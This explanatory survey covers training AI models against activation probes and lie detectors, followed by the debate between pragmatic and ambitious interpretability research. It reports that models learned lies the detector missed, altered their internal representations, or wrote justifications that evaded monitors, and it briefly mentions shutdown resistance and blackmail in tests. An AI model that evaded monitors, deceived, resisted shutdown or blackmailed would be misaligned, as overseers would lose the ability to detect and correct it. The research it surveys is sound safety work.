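A model's activations can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method at Goodfire to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B-IT:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. The model reconsiders each suspect claim and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
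3. Further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. Their score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, is the reward.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations, though it could still learn to produce wording that the probes score too highly.

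The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but the trained model alone made only 10% fewer. Another 35 points came from the model making fewer false claims after corrections were inserted into its answer as it wrote, and the remaining 13 came from the false claims those corrections fixed. The same probes and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's false claims by about 30%. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, although one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less.

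Using the probes as the reward cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web searches would have cost $344,000. The cost comparison doesn't show whether Gemini's own grades would have trained a better model. Gemini also labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so any consistent mistakes it made could have affected both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

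### What happens to the detector

Researchers can train against a probe in two ways, and the choice strongly affects whether the probe still works afterwards. They can add the probe's score to the loss and calculate how each weight should change to lower it, which directly alters the activations the probe reads. Or they can use the score only as a reward for finished answers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares the two methods, using probes that detect harmful answers in Mistral and Llama models.

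After 400 direct updates on Mistral, the original probe ranked a random harmful answer above a harmless one only 30% of the time, worse than guessing. New probes trained on the same model scored 83–87%, so the model still contained the information in another form. When the researchers used the probe as a reward instead, it scored 84–86%, close to the 87% it had without any penalty for harm. However, the model then refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% under direct training.

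*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) similarly found that toxicity stayed easier to detect when the probe was used only to help choose between the two answers in each pair. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), new probes could still separate harmful from harmless text almost as well as before training.

A new probe can succeed even when training has worked, because a model has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them. Developers can therefore often repair a monitor by training a new probe, but they need correctly labelled examples. People can label toxic text by reading it, but lies are harder to label because a good lie looks like an honest answer.

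### Training with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), of the nonprofit research institute FAR.AI, tested what happens when the trait is lying. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, they built 65,000 conversations in which a system prompt states some facts and a user asks about them. In one, the prompt states that an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation has two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the stated facts.

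They trained a linear probe for lies on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the probe caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2. This represents a company whose cheap raters prefer a pleasant lie unless the detector warns them. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying at random therefore earns more reward than honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses can gain reward by lying even against a much better detector.

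After reinforcement learning on its own answers, Llama-3.1-8B usually lied in over 85% of its answers when the detector used in training caught less than about 70–75% of lies. With a detector that caught 95%, it lied in 8%. Detectors that caught more lies also raised more false alarms. One that caught 91% of lies flagged about 1% of honest answers, compared with 0.1% for one that caught 68%.

Models that learned only from fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracies. These models could not try different lies to see which ones worked.

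The penalty for drifting from the original model also mattered. Training maximised

reward − β · drift

where drift measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought lying close to zero, while a small one produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With a detector that caught about 90%, β made much less difference. This protection depends on the starting model being honest, and it can be expensive. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, a drift penalty completely prevented a model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, which ordinary fine-tuning taught with about 30% accuracy.

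In February 2026, FAR.AI published a second study in a more realistic coding environment, where models could cheat on a task instead of contradicting a stated fact. Some models changed their internal representations so that the detector no longer worked, and others wrote justifications for their deceptive answers that got past it. A strong enough drift penalty, combined with a penalty from the detector, suppressed both behaviors. A strong drift penalty had also helped in the earlier study.

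### Should developers train deployed models this way?

Training against lie detectors could turn a model that lies detectably into one that lies undetectably, and detectors are among the few ways to notice a model deceiving its developers. Cundy and Gleave accept much of this argument, writing that optimising against a monitor generally seems unwise and that their reward scheme still favours any lie that escapes detection. A larger model might also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. Developers of reasoning models have also been using weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model.

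They nevertheless expect developers to adopt such methods, because detectors reduce the need for expensive human checks. A company might even train against a probe unintentionally, by showing its raters the probe's warnings and then training on their ratings. Their results also show that training against a detector can produce an honest model. They advise using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training on fixed answers, keeping the trained model close to an honest one, and leaving some monitors out of training to check whether the model has adapted.

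This advice seems reasonable for faults that people can verify another way, such as false statements about public facts. It is much riskier for strategic deception, because developers don't have the confirmed examples needed to show that a detector catches 90% of cases.

Training can also weaken a detector that is kept out of the loss. In the Mistral experiments, the researchers trained the model against a probe at layer 19, but probes at other layers, from about layer 6 onwards, also lost accuracy. A held-out probe for the same concept could therefore fail along with the one used in training. A check that relies on different evidence, such as comparing answers with known facts, is safer.

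Developers can also make a held-out detector less reliable by using it repeatedly. If a deceptive model has a 20% chance of passing the check, and a company retrains until a model passes, five independent attempts that each produce a deceptive model have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of getting at least one through. The company should therefore save at least one check for the end, and investigate the cause of any failure instead of just training again.

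Training has succeeded if the trait no longer appears on a measure that wasn't used in training. Cundy and Gleave's experiment comes close to this standard because a separate model judged, independently of the detector, whether each answer contradicted the stated facts. The test should include prompts that resemble the training data, where misalignment can survive, and should be repeated after longer training. Developers should also check that the model still performs well on other tasks and that better data wouldn't have achieved the same result. They could test a deployed model by asking it about facts they control, such as a log entry they wrote, but this can expose only lies about things they thought to plant.

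## Should researchers seek full explanations or useful partial ones?

Since 2025, interpretability researchers have argued openly about what the field should aim for. Some want to use whatever partial understanding helps with a safety problem now. Others want to keep pursuing a full explanation of neural networks. Sceptics doubt that anyone will find one, and would rather study models at a higher level than neurons and circuits. Hardly anyone wants the other kinds of work to stop entirely, so the debate is about what most researchers should do next.

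### The pragmatic case

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues first cite the disappointing results of that work. Sparse autoencoders make persistent errors, self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret, and models designed to be interpretable cost too much to compete with leading ones. Models have also become harder to explain because they now reason at length, use tools and act over many turns.

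They also argue that partial understanding has been useful anyway. Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, although they knew little about how it recognised tests. Nanda gave this example first in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction. Another project found features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. Steering with these features made models invent answers, or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

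Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers who want advanced AI to go well should usually choose a safety problem and judge every method by how much it helps solve that problem. They accept the objection that a few disappointing years don't show that full explanations are impossible, and they call the search for them one bet among several. But they claim that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on safety problems in current models.

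### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Nobody can yet test a method on the future models that worry safety researchers most. Nanda and colleagues therefore choose a goal, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task that researchers can measure now and that should track progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

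The team adopted this approach after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. It had mostly measured how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned more by testing the prediction that probes made from SAE features would do better on unfamiliar prompts, which mostly turned out to be false.

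A proxy task can also test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. The base model could continue these sentences fairly well, so the further training seemed to have mainly taught the reasoning model when to go back. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

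Nanda and colleagues also advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. In their study of shutdown resistance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over shutting down. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they saw no need to examine its activations. Simple methods like this will solve fewer problems if models write down less of their reasoning, as recent ones do.

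Researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task can score well without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test set full of them and still miss strategic deception. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace a proxy that has stopped being useful.

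Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic relies less on proxy tasks. According to Nanda and colleagues, it explores a question freely, then checks its findings with an objective task. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. A numerical target could have spoiled the result. If the team had searched for the vector that caused the most blackmail, the measured rate would have been little evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

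Nanda and colleagues think free exploration suits a team with good judgement and early access to new models. They advise most researchers to limit it to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then drop the project if they can't find a task that confirms their insight.

### The ambitious case

The same month, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the search for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao's main premise is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. A method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning, like a bug fix found by changing a program's settings until the bug went away. If researchers know why a method works, they can better predict which changes would break it.

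Gao also argues that understanding a mechanism helps when several explanations fit the same behaviour, such as when it is unclear whether a model is scheming. Similarly, programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but each attempt gives them little information. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

Critics worry that ambitious researchers can't tell whether they are making progress. Gao replies that they can measure it with strict tests, such as causal scrubbing or replacing a model's activations with ones guessed from written explanations. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and make them stricter over time. Gao concedes that this creates an incentive problem, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no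 more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

Gao's tests partly address the pragmatists' complaint about SAEs because they check explanations that people can read, while an SAE can achieve accurate reconstruction even if nobody understands its features. But Nanda and colleagues want evidence of practical benefits, and a better causal scrubbing score wouldn't by itself show that anyone could use the explanation to make a model safer.

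Gao's evidence of progress comes from sparse models, which OpenAI trained to have few connections. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing "Mary" has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour that is roughly as complex. Nanda and colleagues object that such models are too expensive to replace leading ones, and that findings from very small models may not generalise.

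Gao agrees that the method can't scale to leading models, but hopes it could produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Patterns that recur in that model might then help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. The sparse circuit for closing brackets gives this hope a little support, because studying it led researchers to predict a mistake that ordinary models did make on long lists.

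The Alignment Research Center has a different ambitious plan, which doesn't require people to understand the explanation. As Winer describes it, researchers would detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. They could do this without having seen a single failure, which would be a large advantage over testing. However, the model could also lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors.

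### Can anyone hold all the detail?

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, nobody will achieve it, because models absorb too much detail about the world. Looking up only the details relevant to each question wouldn't make the person certain of the answer, because they would still have to know the whole model to show that nothing elsewhere in it could overturn that answer.

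Ambitious researchers could settle for answers that are probably right. The commenter replied that self-repair makes even this hard, and that such a modest aim might as well be called pragmatic. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

Another commenter defended the ambitious aim because many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then use it to improve the model, which creates an incentive to hide the signal. Researchers who understood the whole mechanism could correct the fault at its source, and the model might be less able to hide anything from them. A third commenter thought this understated the problem, because a model might encrypt its thoughts so that a black-box monitor could not read them.

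The training experiments with SAE features give some support to this argument. When researchers penalised 20 features linked to misalignment, longer training produced a way around them. The list of 20 features didn't include this new route, which a complete explanation would have had to include. But the argument is about what a full explanation would be worth, so the objection that nobody can produce one still stands. No one has a full explanation of even a small language model, so researchers can't yet test whether one would resist concealment.

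### The argument from complexity

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Their premise is that complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, have properties that the parts lack. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributes. If AI models are complex systems too, researchers should start from patterns across many neurons.

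Potts replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists don't seem discouraged by their harder task. Researchers can record and change every number in a network, which no biologist can do with a brain. This makes experiments easier but doesn't guarantee simple answers. The comparison with weather is also incomplete, since forecasters rely on equations of fluid motion that physicists can derive from the behaviour of molecules. High-level theories are more trustworthy when someone knows why they hold and where they stop working.

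Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a large model can be compressed into an explanation a person could grasp. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might take up a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A shorter explanation has to omit something, and it is likely to omit the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the cases where an AI system is dangerous.

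Few researchers expect to explain a whole model in one paragraph, and the size comparison is a good argument against trying. But people can divide a long explanation between them, and a single behaviour may have a short explanation even in a huge model. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. The circuit for "Mary", for example, accounts for GPT-2's average preference between two names but doesn't explain why the model fails on particular prompts.

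Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, which they summarise as more than a decade of excitement with almost no returns. Their examples include:

- **Saliency maps:** a 2020 paper found that these maps of important pixels barely changed when researchers randomised some of a model's layers.
- **Neurons in BERT:** in 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron, but it vanished when they used a different dataset.
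- **Chinchilla:** in 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of this 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts did worse after a slight change in the task's format.

The first example is a weak argument against mechanistic interpretability, because Chris Olah introduced the term partly to distinguish tracing circuits from saliency maps. The effort that the Chinchilla work required is also weaker evidence now that software agents can describe and test individual neurons. Explanations that fail on new data are still a problem, as the disagreements between published circuits show.

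Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It identifies directions for high-level properties such as honesty and uses them to monitor or change a model. They point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to them that overall organisation matters more than individual parts. However, representation engineering has mixed support when judged by the same standard of practical results. On AxBench, LAT, one of its methods, did much worse than prompting at both steering and detection, while a simple difference in means was among the best detectors.

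The two approaches can also overlap. A reader of their essay described a study of a three-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Removing 13 of 15 features associated with the fine-tuning had almost no effect on the model's predictions. When the researchers grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is a small result, but it suggests researchers can find high-level patterns by starting from small parts.

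### Does analysis lead to better models?

Some sceptics think networks may be understandable but not worth the effort of understanding, because engineers can improve models by trial and error. Potts replies that engineering fields benefit from theories in the long run, and compares AI without theories to epidemiology without genetics.

Potts also lists cases where analysis led to improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of examining image models to find a model that beat the best existing classifiers. The discovery of induction heads, which continue sequences such as "ABABA", later helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer.

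A related doubt comes from Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge. Potts answers with the example of how transformers represent word order. Early models gave each position in a text its own fixed code, and more computing power would not have made this work for very long texts. Researchers studied the limits of this method and found better codes that scaled.

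These examples support careful analysis in general more than the search for circuits. Potts describes the work on word order as interpretability "in a broad sense", which covers much that Hendrycks and Hiscott would also welcome. Potts is more cautious in his claims about safety, and the essay recommends, among other things, that the field diversify away from AI safety and find concrete successes elsewhere.

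### Anthropic's change of priorities

Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Lindsey said the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the company's current needs. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need monitors that read activations. After incidents such as the attacks on real organisations' systems, investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and which details of the situation influenced it. Lindsey adds that alignment training often generalises poorly, and the team wants to predict how future training will affect a model's behaviour.

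The team still pursues part of its older aim through basic research on how models think and generalise, but it now studies this at several levels of abstraction. That is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended, although Anthropic's researchers still work on individual neurons too. The team's practical work also needs basic research, for example on how often the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built misdescribe an activation.

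### Disagreements about facts

One factual dispute is whether networks consist of parts that people can describe. According to an October 2026 Newsroom America report, Cammarata had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, but now thinks neurons are clear enough to study directly, with software agents running many of the experiments.

If Cammarata is right, superposition is no longer a good reason to give up on full explanations. Researchers would still have to deal with self-repair, random sampling and behaviour that unfolds over many turns, which Nanda and colleagues also describe as obstacles.

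Researchers also disagree about how much of a model's performance an explanation must recover to cover the dangerous parts. In an earlier dialogue between researchers, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argued for about 99%. As an invented example, if guessing from word frequencies alone gives a loss of 7, a small model gets 3.5 and a large model gets 2, then the small model achieves (7 − 3.5) / (7 − 2), or 70%, of the large model's improvement over guessing. An explanation that recovered 70% of the large model's improvement might therefore cover only abilities the small model already had. The participant roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% would account for performance no better than GPT-3.5's.

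The other participant found this "a compelling point" but thought the important differences between the models might be concentrated in a few places. If so, researchers could explain those places and leave much of the rest unexplained. Some of the missing performance might also come from ablation damage rather than an undiscovered mechanism. Researchers can investigate both possibilities by experiment.

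### Disagreements about time

Researchers who agree about every experiment could still choose different work because they disagree about how soon very advanced AI will arrive. Nanda and colleagues want results within about ten years, and they think it is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that they give that period special weight. A commenter defending Gao thought there might be more than a few years left, and that AI systems could do much of the work. On this view, a research programme is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, even if its current results look very limited.

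The pragmatic argument still has some force if researchers expect more time. Nanda and colleagues say they would want frequent practical tests even if such AI were 20 years away, because research goes faster when people find out early that an idea is wrong. Automation could help both approaches, since agents that can describe thousands of neurons could contribute to a full explanation or investigate a particular fault more quickly.

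### Disagreements about "understanding"

The participants in the dialogue also disagreed about whether induction heads exist. They roughly agreed that replacing such a head with a program that only continues repeated sequences would recover perhaps 10–20% of the performance lost by ablating it. One concluded that induction poorly explains what the head does. The other thought the discovery still showed that models contain real structure, which a random network would not have. More measurements wouldn't settle this, because one wanted a nearly complete explanation and the other would accept the gist.

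How complete an explanation needs to be depends partly on its purpose. An engineer can repair a fault after finding one important cause, without understanding the rest of the model. Someone who wants to prove that a model contains no deceptive feature has to account for almost everything in it. The participant who was content with the gist agreed about this case, and guessed that the standard would have to be around 99.9%.
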